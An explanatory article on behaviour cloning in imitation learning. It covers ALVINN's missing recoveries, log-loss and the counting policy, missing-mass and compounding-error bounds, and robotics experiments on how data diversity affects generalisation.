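# Behaviour cloning with gaps in the expert data: why it fails and how overconfidence makes it worse

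## What behaviour cloning is and what its data can leave out

Behaviour cloning teaches a machine a task by example. An expert, usually a person, does the task many times while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. Supervised learning (fitting a model to pairs of inputs and correct outputs) then produces a model that predicts the expert's action from the situation, and that model is used to perform the task. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward. Behaviour cloning suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example.

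Behaviour cloning is common in current machine learning, sometimes under other names. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations across robots, simulation and feedback from real runs as the sources from which robots learn physical behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes game characters that learn lifelike movement from motion capture or human demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning of language models is also cloning, in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the experts are whoever wrote the example answers. In both robotics and language, cloning is often just the first stage. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order as cloning a large set of demonstrations and then improving the result by reinforcement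 learning.

In its basic form, behaviour cloning learns about the task only from the recordings, so if they omit something the task needs, nothing else in the training supplies it.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

This difficulty is nearly as old as the method. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image. Its output was a row of 45 units, each standing for a different sharpness of turn, and the van followed the most active one.

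In that version, Pomerleau trained the network without a human driver, using 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The van then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau was still only planning to train the network on a person's driving, but he already warned that it "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving", because it also has to learn how to get back to the centre after a mistake. The artificial pictures showed the road from many positions, but a competent driver stays in the middle, so a recording of good driving contains few recoveries.

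*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) presented a working system based on this plan, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described the procedure more fully. A person drove for about five minutes at roughly four miles an hour while the network trained on each camera image, with the driver's current steering direction as the correct output. The resulting data contained no examples of recovering from mistakes, and it could also be repetitive. A long straight stretch filled the training set with near-identical images, and the network would "forget" what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.

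Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each image sideways in 25-centimetre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match, so one real image became 15 training examples. The network trained on a store of 200 road scenes. In each round, the 15 new examples replaced the ten scenes on which the network had the lowest error and five others chosen at random, which kept easy stretches of straight road from crowding out other scenes. Trained this way, the van drove at up to 20 miles an hour, its top speed.

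### States, actions and rollouts

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the vocabulary. A robot on a grid starts in a west room or an east room, walks to a key in the hall between them, picks it up, walks to a locked door and opens it. Its six actions are four moves, picking up and opening. An expert has recorded 100 demonstrations of 20 steps each. Every demonstration has 18 moves, one pick-up and, as its last step, one opening. Ninety demonstrations start in the west room and ten in the east room.

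The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this task, it is the robot's cell and whether the robot holds the key. An *action* is what the robot does in one step. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *horizon* $H$ is its number of steps, which is 20 here. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states with the action the expert took in each. The 100 demonstrations therefore contain 2,000 state-action pairs, of which 1,800 are moves, 100 are pick-ups and 100 are openings.

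A *policy* gives a probability for each action in each state. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ means the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and the probabilities in any one state add up to 1. Real robots rarely have access to the full state, and instead use camera images and other sensor readings. Santana notes that the same algorithms run on such observations, though they may perform worse where the readings leave out something that matters.

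A *rollout* is one run of a policy in the environment. The robot starts in a room, the policy chooses an action, the robot moves to a new state, and this repeats until the episode ends. In a test on recorded data, by contrast, the next state comes from the recording whatever action the policy chose. One wrong step in a rollout can lead to states where further mistakes are more likely, which is called compounding error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list compounding error as one of the differences from ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

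The measure of success is $J(\pi)$, the average total reward over rollouts of the policy $\pi$. If opening the door earns 1 and everything else earns 0, $J$ is the share of episodes in which the door opens. The recordings contain no rewards. Foster and colleagues judge a cloned policy by the expert's $J$ minus the clone's, and do not assume the expert is optimal.

### The log-loss objective

Training needs a number that measures how badly a policy fits the recordings. The usual choice is log loss: for each recorded pair, take the probability the policy gave to the expert's action and then the negative of its logarithm. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. A probability of zero costs infinity. With $n$ demonstrations, the cloned policy is the one that minimises the sum:

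$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

Here $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. In the key-and-door task the sum has 2,000 terms.

Santana derives the formula from maximum likelihood, assuming that the recorded pairs are independent. The probability that a policy would choose all the expert's actions is then the product of its probabilities for each one, and the goal is to maximise this product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Foster and colleagues call the scheme "ubiquitous in practice" and note that it is also the basis of autoregressive language modelling, in which a model predicts text one token at a time. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a common substitute is the squared distance between the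 predicted action and the expert's.

When the states are few enough to list in a table, counting solves the problem exactly. Let $N(s)$ be the number of times the demonstrations visit state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ the number of times the expert took action $a$ there. The solution is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} N(s,a)/N(s) & \text{if } N(s) > 0 \\ 1/A & \text{if } N(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the number of available actions. To see why, take two actions $a$ and $b$ that the expert used in the same state, and move a sliver $\varepsilon$ of probability from $b$ to $a$. The loss falls by about $\varepsilon N(s,a)/\pi(a \mid s)$ and rises by about $\varepsilon N(s,b)/\pi(b \mid s)$. At the minimum no such move helps, so the ratio of count to probability must be the same for both actions, and the probabilities must be proportional to the counts. An action the expert never took in that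 state gets zero, since any probability it received would come out of a recorded action's share and raise the loss.

The second line of the formula is a convention. A state that no demonstration visits contributes no term to the sum, so the loss is the same whatever the policy does there. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse this counting policy and remark that maximum likelihood gives no rule for breaking such ties. They fill the blank with equal probabilities, as do Wagenmaker and colleagues. (Both papers keep a separate table for each step of the episode. A single table is enough for the grid.)

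Most real tasks have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so examples from one state change the action probabilities in others. This is how a clone can act sensibly in states the expert never visited. In those states, the table would spread probability evenly over the actions, but the network extrapolates from other states and may be confidently wrong.

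### Three kinds of gap

In every demonstration, the expert in the grid picks up the key before reaching the locked door, so being at the door without the key is an unseen state. A policy that misses the pick-up once and continues along the expert's route will still arrive there. The table then gives each of the six actions a probability of one sixth. A network may well open the door, because the state differs from a familiar one only in the missing key. Gammelli and colleagues give a driving example, in which a robot that clones an expert's turns across a city can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Rajaraman and colleagues write in their analysis that in such states the learner knows neither the expert's policy nor where the different actions lead.

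The demonstrations do show starts in the east room, but only ten, and those episodes supply 200 of the 2,000 pairs. For a table, ten visits give a rougher estimate than ninety. A network has a further problem. Its average loss is 0.9 times the loss on west-room episodes plus 0.1 times the loss on east-room episodes, so a decrease of 0.01 in the west-room loss cancels an increase of 0.09 in the east-room loss. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) makes the general point that behaviours with more state-action pairs have more influence on the robot's actions, although frequency need not match importance, since a rare behaviour may be the one that keeps the robot safe.

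The data can also include a state but omit an action that the expert sometimes takes there. Suppose each room has a pillar on the way out, and the expert passes it on the north side nine times in ten and on the south side otherwise. The probability that every demonstration misses the southern route is $0.9^{90}$, about 1 in 13,000, for ninety demonstrations in the west room, but $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, for ten in the east room. If all ten miss it, the counting policy gives the southern step in the east room a probability of zero. This does no harm while both sides are open, but it matters if something out of the robot's view blocks the northern side. It also matters if reinforcement learning is to follow, because a method that learns from the policy's own rollouts gets no evidence about an action the policy never tries.

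Whether the data contain a rare situation or a rare action depends on what the policy can distinguish. Pick-ups make up only 5% of the recorded actions. A policy that made every move correctly and opened the door correctly, but never picked up the key, would match 95% of the recorded actions and fail every episode. The exact table still gives the pick-up a probability of 1, because the expert picked up the key all 100 times it was in the key's cell without the key in hand. If the robot's camera is too coarse to tell that cell from the two before it, the three cells merge into one apparent state with 200 moves and 100 pick-ups, and the probability of picking up falls to one third. The same demonstrations then contain a minority action in a common situation instead of a rare situation with one clear answer.

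### Entropy, and choosing an action from the probabilities

*Policy entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability in a state:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. For six actions, the maximum is $\ln 6$, about 1.79. An even choice between two actions has entropy 0.69, and the nine-to-one choice at the pillar has 0.33.

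The counting policy has maximum entropy in a state the expert never visited, but its entropy drops to zero after a single visit because the only recorded action gets a probability of one. This certainty is overconfident, since one observation cannot establish what the expert always does. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe the same tendency in standard cloning, which can overcommit to the observed behaviour where demonstrations are sparse.

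A policy gives each action a probability, and the robot must choose one action. It can *sample*, drawing an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely action. This choice can determine whether a rollout succeeds. With the coarse camera, the most likely action near the key is always a move, so a robot that always takes the most likely action walks past the key in every episode. A robot that samples picks up the key on about a third of its passes. However, sampling can also introduce errors. If a policy leaves 1% of its probability on a wrong action at every step, a sampled episode of 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong action, while always taking the most likely action avoids these errors.

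A robot that always takes the most likely action can also get trapped. In a grid where each action has a fixed result, a robot that returns to an earlier state will repeat what it did there and go round the same loop until the episode ends. Sampling gives it a chance to leave if some other action has a probability above zero. Near-ties cause a different problem. Pomerleau found in 1988 that at a fork in the road, the network could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them.

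## Situations the expert never showed

Demonstrations are a sample of the expert's behaviour, so they can lack rare situations by chance. If a state occurs in a fraction $p$ of the expert's episodes, it is absent from all $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. For example, a starting cell that the expert uses in 1% of episodes is absent from 100 demonstrations with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 300 demonstrations, the probability falls to about 5%.

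### Missing mass

A real task has many rare states, and any set of demonstrations includes some and omits others. *Missing mass* is the total probability of the omitted ones. For a given step of the episode, let $p(s)$ be the probability that the expert is in state $s$, and let $N(s)$ be the number of demonstrations that are in $s$ at that step. The missing mass is

$$M = \sum_{s:\,N(s)=0} p(s)$$

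This is the chance that the expert, in a new episode, would be in a state for which the recordings contain no action. Its value depends on which episodes the recordings happen to contain. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_{s} p(s)\,(1-p(s))^n$$

If the expert starts in each of 100 cells equally often and records 100 demonstrations, the fraction of new episodes that would start in a cell missing from the recordings is, on average, $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.366$, or about 0.37.

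The probabilities $p(s)$ are usually unknown, but Rajaraman and colleagues derive a bound that holds whatever they are. Each term of the sum, $p(1-p)^n$, is small for a very rare state, because the expert is hardly ever there, and small for a common state, because the demonstrations almost certainly include it. The derivative of the term is $(1-p)^{n-1}(1-(n+1)p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/(n+1)$. The largest possible value is therefore

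$$\frac{n^n}{(n+1)^{n+1}} \le \frac{4}{9n}$$

With $|S|$ states there are $|S|$ such terms, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{4|S|}{9n}$$

For the 100 starting cells, the bound is 0.44 and the true average is 0.37. Halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations. The states that contribute most are those the expert visits about once in $n+1$ episodes, so the larger the dataset, the rarer these states are.

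Missing mass includes only states that the expert visits, so it excludes being at the locked door without the key. A clone reaches such states only through its own mistakes, which the next section covers.

### What the missing states cost

Rajaraman and colleagues convert missing mass into lost reward. They allow a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so an episode is worth at most $H$. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a clone that uses a table copies the expert perfectly in every recorded state and can differ only in the others. Averaged over the steps of the expert's episodes, it therefore chooses a wrong action with probability at most $4|S|/(9n)$. One wrong action can forfeit the reward of every later step, and this raises the possible loss to $H^2$ times that probability:

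$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat{\pi})] \lesssim \min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{n}\right\}$$

$\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The number of available actions does not appear in the bound. If the expert takes different actions in the same state, the bound grows by a factor of $\log n$.

This guarantee can be very weak. A grid of 50 cells has 100 states, because the robot either has the key or does not. With a horizon of 20 and 100 demonstrations, the bound, including its constant factor, is about 178, although no policy can lose more than 20. Getting the bound below 20 takes about 890 demonstrations. The clone in the grid would do much better than the bound, because the expert follows a few routes and the demonstrations cover nearly every state on them. The bound is so much higher because it also has to hold for tasks in which most states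 are rare.

For such a task, no other learning method can do better by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment with one common state, many rare states and a dead end. Each rare state has probability $1/(n+1)$, the probability at which a state contributes most to missing mass. The correct action in each state is chosen at random. Taking it earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new state drawn from the same probabilities, while any other action leads to the dead end, which gives no reward for the rest of the episode.

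In an unrecorded state of this environment, the learner can only guess, because the expert's actions in other states are unrelated to the correct one here and the learner does not know where any action leads. With six actions, a guess is wrong five times in six. With 100 rare states and 999 demonstrations, each step has a 3.7% chance of presenting an unrecorded state, and a 20-step episode by the expert has a 53% chance of containing at least one. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain how the loss adds up in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. The probability that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is about $|S|t/n$, and from then on it loses 1 per step. Adding $|S|t/n$ over all $H$ steps gives a total of order $|S|H^2/n$.

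The result holds even if the learner can query the expert while acting, as in DAgger, where the expert gives the correct action for states the learner reaches. In this environment, any action other than the expert's leads to the dead end, where the learner can learn nothing. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which produces ordinary demonstrations. Queries can still help in tasks where the robot can recover from mistakes.

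Knowing the dynamics (where each action leads from each state) also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm is for a learner that knows both the dynamics and the starting probabilities. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. For episodes that reach other states, it calculates which actions would make its own visits to states match the expert's visits in the second half. This lets the learner plan a way back after a mistake. The loss is then at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$. For a horizon of 100, this reduces the factor that depends on the horizon from 10,000 to 1,000.

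In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that with at least three states, the learner's worst-case shortfall against the expert grows at least as fast as $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the episode length, even if the learner knows the dynamics perfectly. Such a learner can predict where each action leads, but not which action the expert prefers. If an episode starts in a state missing from the expert data and stays there whatever the robot does, the learner has to guess what the expert would do.

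### From tables to neural networks

The worst case depends on states being unrelated to one another. Networks trained on camera images work in many new states because those states resemble recorded ones. If images were unrelated, cloning from them would be hopeless, because a robot almost never receives exactly the same image twice. The missing mass would be close to 1, and the bound would be useless.

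The formula $(1-p)^n$ is still useful if we apply it to kinds of situation instead of exact states. Suppose that 5% of kitchens have an unusual drawer handle that needs a different grip. The probability that eight randomly chosen kitchens all lack it is $0.95^8$, or 66%. For 32 kitchens, it is 19%. Recording another hundred demonstrations in the same kitchens doesn't change these probabilities. By this reasoning, a demonstration in a new place should be worth more than a repeat in an old one, at least once the policy has enough repeats to learn the movement.

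### Experiments that separate diversity from quantity

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this on real robots in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts. Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single environment. In another, they recorded 120 demonstrations with the same object in each of 32 environments. In a third, they varied both, using 32 environments with a different object in each.

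They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects or environments, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations for each. They tested every policy on objects or environments that were not in its training data, and human testers scored each stage of the task for a total between 0 and 1. On new objects, policies scored above 0.8 on both tasks with eight training objects and above 0.9 with 32. New environments were harder than new objects. In the pouring task with eight training objects, a policy trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did much worse than one trained on all of them, but with 32 objects the difference almost disappeared.

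Lin and colleagues found that the distance from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of environments or objects. The total number of demonstrations had no such clear relationship with the score. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per pair. More environments also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the benefit did not come just from having more data.

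The recipe of 32 environment-object pairs with 50 demonstrations each was also tested on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Across all four tasks, success rates in eight new environments with new objects were between 85% and 92.5%. The power law is less reliable for forecasting, because each curve was fitted to only six points and the prediction that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs was not tested.

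Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, repeated the design with policies that receive an image with a box marking the target object. The two scaling tasks were throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, with 16 kinds of object and 100 demonstrations of each. They trained 76 policies on different combinations and gave each 480 trials with unseen objects in an unseen environment. Policies trained on more kinds of object scored higher at every number of demonstrations per object. In rubbish disposal, halving the demonstrations made a noticeable difference with four kinds of object but almost none with 16.

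Wu and colleagues also found that an exponential curve, which levels off sooner, fitted their results better than a power law. They tested only five object counts, from 1 to 16, which is little evidence for choosing between curves, but every curve they tried had diminishing returns. Among 20 random sets of eight objects, performance also depended strongly on how much the shapes varied, especially for rubbish disposal.

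Simulation allows a cleaner comparison because new environments are easy to create. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to build simulated scenes from images of real ones. For a cup-stacking task, they increased the number of scenes from 10 to 1,000 but kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations. Success on 100 unseen test scenes rose consistently, even though with 1,000 scenes each one supplied only about one demonstration.

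They also did the reverse, keeping nine scenes and adding demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives the success rate over 100 trials. "Training scenes" are new arrangements of the nine scenes, with different lighting and clutter.

| Training data | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | 66% | 52% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 76% | 49% |
| 2,000 demonstrations plus corrections | 87% | 73% |

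Doubling the demonstrations improved performance in the training scenes but not in new ones, where it fell by three points, which is within the noise for 100 trials. Adding corrections, which were expert actions in states the policy itself had reached, improved performance in both training and new scenes, so new scenes are not the only useful addition to the data. The new test scenes all derived from two held-out originals, so this is a narrow test of novelty.

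Diversity also matters in the broad first stage of training. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three samples of equal size from a collection of more than a million robot recordings. The first came from a tenth of the settings, the second came from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the final test, and the third contained a tenth of the recordings of every task. After identical further training on four test tasks, the average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The third sample, which was the most varied, gave the best result even though only 59% of its recordings showed the skills the test needed, compared with 71% in the sample chosen for relevance.

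A minimum number of repeats is still necessary. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026), a study of robot hands that grasp an object and open it, varied the number of demonstrations of one object from 5 to 50. A standard diffusion policy (a network that generates movements by removing noise from random ones) failed with 5 or 10 demonstrations and reached only 30–40% success with 20 to 50. The study's own method needed five per object. When the researchers instead spread 44 demonstrations over 4, 7 or 11 objects, performance improved at first as the number of objects increased, then levelled off.

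### What a network can fill in, and what it cannot

Much of a network's ability to handle new scenes comes from data other than the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues started from an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures, and their policy scored 0.90 on pouring. The same network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations scored 0.03. The demonstrations, which came from 32 environments, were therefore enough only for a policy that could already recognise objects and layouts.

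*π0.5* (2025), which describes a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, provides similar evidence on a larger scale. The model trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, plus data from other robots and from the web, and then worked in homes that were not in its training data. Removing the data from other robots made it significantly worse at household tasks. Removing the web data did not significantly affect those tasks, but it made the model worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Unfamiliar drawer handles were a persistent problem. Pictures from the web can help a robot recognise a handle, but they do not include the movements needed to open the drawer.

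Diversity in the data helps most when it covers what will change in use. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on video data for robot learning, reviews earlier experiments and notes that factors such as backgrounds stop limiting performance once the data covers them well, while camera position remains the hardest factor. Filming a thousand kitchens from the same height would still leave a gap in camera positions.

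Variety in how the expert acts, as distinct from variety in the situations, can do harm. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied the shape of the expert's movements. Some variation helped because it took the robot through more states, but too much gave the policy conflicting examples for similar states, and more consistent demonstrations worked better in larger datasets. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates demonstrations automatically, also found that success peaked at a moderate level of variety. Success tracked the coverage of the whole dataset more closely than the number of different solutions to the same starting arrangement. Shi and colleagues identified differences in speed between human operators as one harmful kind of variety. Correcting for them improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the data in the first stage of training.

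This may be why extra demonstrations of a single task sometimes make a policy worse. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a comparison of cloning methods, found that for many combinations of method and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and in some cases fell. More recordings of a familiar situation add few new states but can add more ways of moving through the old ones.

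## How one mistake leads to more

A clone that arrives at the locked door without the key is in a state the expert never reaches. This is an example of *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it receives in use. A cloned policy trains on the states the expert reached but acts in the states it reaches itself, so each mistake can increase the difference.

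*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action almost always predicts the current one. A network that receives its previous action as an input can therefore score well on recordings by repeating it. On the road, if the network brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input and the car keeps braking. De Haan and colleagues (2019) had explained such failures as confusion between the causes of the expert's actions and things merely correlated with them. Spencer and colleagues disagree because the network in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data from all states. They attribute the failures to a small prediction error that is concentrated where feedback magnifies it.

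### The quadratic bound

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much a small error rate can reduce a clone's total reward. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert at step $t$ of an expert's episode, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $H$ steps.

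Now imagine the clone and the expert starting in the same state, with every chance event in the environment turning out the same way for both. They stay together until the clone first chooses a different action. The probability that they have parted by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is never more than $H\varepsilon$. Once they have parted, the clone can lose up to 1 per step. Adding this up over the episode gives

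$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i \le H^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

Rajaraman and colleagues give a version that is easy to put numbers into. If the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and gets nothing from its first mistake onwards, the expected number of lost steps is

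$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no recovery, the expected loss is about 2.0 steps for a horizon of 20 and 37 for a horizon of 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.2 and 1. Making the episode five times as long therefore multiplies the loss by about 19 when there is no recovery, compared with five when each mistake affects only one step.

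Errors can also compound without making every later prediction wrong. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item, the model is wrong 1% of the time. When it predicts from its own outputs instead, the example's formula gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100.

No better bound is possible if the error rate is all we know. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which a clone with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses an amount proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$. But their example assumes that error rate without showing that cloning would produce it, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves the task perfectly from a single demonstration. The environment with many rare states, from the previous section, is stronger evidence because the errors there result from the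 limited data.

### Recoverability

How much a mistake costs depends on whether anyone could put it right. To measure this, let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert takes over from the next step. The *recoverability parameter* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\,\bigl[Q_h(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_h(s,a)\bigr]$$

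(If the action is better than the expert's, the difference is negative and counts as zero.) A car that drifts slightly on a wide road has a small $\mu$, because a good driver can straighten up within a second or two. Beside a cliff, $\mu$ can equal all the remaining reward. $\mu$ also depends on the time limit. In the key-and-door task the expert needs all 20 steps, so one wasted move loses the whole reward. With 30 steps, an expert who took over after a wrong move near the start would still open the door.

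Ross and colleagues prove that a clone loses at most $\mu H \varepsilon'$ in expected reward compared with the expert, where $\varepsilon'$ is the clone's error rate in the states it reaches itself. They start with an episode in which the clone makes every decision, then give the expert the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the expert makes them all. Each of these $H$ changes affects the expected reward by at most $\mu$ times the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at that step. With $\mu = 1$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1.

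However, a test on recordings measures $\varepsilon$, the error rate in the expert's states, and $\varepsilon'$ can be far higher. Recoverability describes what the expert could do after a mistake. If the demonstrations contain no recoveries, the clone may not have learned a good action for the same state, even though one exists.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

The quadratic bound was long a standard argument for methods that query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the penalty comes from measuring error one step at a time. Their main guarantee applies to an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and to a clone that minimises log loss. It also requires *realizability*, which means that the policy class $\Pi$ (every policy the model could represent) contains the expert's policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss then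 satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward an episode can bring and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The corresponding bound for a clone that minimises its number of wrong actions has an extra factor of $H$.

The bound can still depend on the horizon through $R$, if every step can earn a reward, or through $|\Pi|$. The grid with 50 cells has 100 states and six actions, so a single table used at every step can represent $6^{100}$ deterministic policies. With $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound then falls below 1 at about 1,460 demonstrations, whether an episode has 20 steps or 200. With a separate table for each of 20 steps, it takes about 28,700 demonstrations. The theorem therefore removes the penalty only when the policy shares its parameters across steps, as nearly all practical systems do. Rajaraman and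 colleagues' quadratic result is for separate tables, so it is consistent with the theorem.

The proof considers whole episodes. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, and otherwise the clone loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The value of $\rho$ is the same over the expert's episodes as over the clone's, because the two are in the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the clone's without an extra factor of $H$.

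Log loss keeps $\rho$ small because minimising it makes the expert's whole sequence of actions as probable as possible. If the resulting clone has a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in an episode, its error rate per step is about 0.5% for a 20-step episode and 0.1% for a 100-step episode. The earlier calculation kept the error rate per step at 1% for every episode length. With shared parameters, longer demonstrations provide more training examples, so the error rate per step can fall.

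A gap in the data makes it hard for the policy class to both contain the expert's policy and be small relative to the number of demonstrations, as the theorem requires. A table that allows any action in any state contains the expert's policy, but also every policy that matches the recordings and differs from the expert in unrecorded states, so the bound is weak. A smaller class gives a useful bound only if it includes the expert's policy, which means that the expert's actions with ordinary drawer handles must largely determine what to do with an unusual one. The theorem also assumes that rollouts have the same starting states and dynamics as the demonstrations. It shows that mistakes are unlikely, but guarantees nothing about the clone's behaviour after one.

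If the class does not contain the expert's policy, as with the coarse camera that cannot distinguish the key's cell from its neighbours, the loss can again grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy in the class makes errors at a rate $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, a clone that minimises wrong actions can lose an amount of order $RH\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, however many demonstrations it has. Log loss still has a horizon-free guarantee if some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole episodes, which is a stricter condition than a low error rate per step. Experts who vary their actions are also harder to copy. In general, the loss then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

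### Continuous actions

The whole-episode argument is based on whether the clone matches the expert's action exactly, which makes sense for a chess move or a word. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, and a clone almost never reproduces them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner given $n$ noiseless examples of a function with limited slope can get within about $1/n$ of it and still miss the exact value with probability 1. The disagreement probability $\rho$ is then 1, which makes the bound useless. Rounding the actions to a finite set leaves a rounding error, which can also compound.

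They then prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look easy to control. The main theorem has these conditions:

- States and actions are vectors of real numbers. The next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, without randomness, and the learner does not know this function.
- The expert's action is a smooth function of the current state, also without randomness.
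- The system is exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially.
- The learner has $n$ demonstrations and no further access to the expert or the environment.
- The learned policy is "simple". Its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random variation around the average is the same in every state.

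Under these conditions there are families of tasks in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for any learning method that produces simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected excess cost of at least

$$C \cdot \min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}$$

$C$ does not depend on $n$ or $H$, and $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 2.7 for 20 steps and 130 for 100 steps. This is a worst case, so a given robot task may not behave this way.

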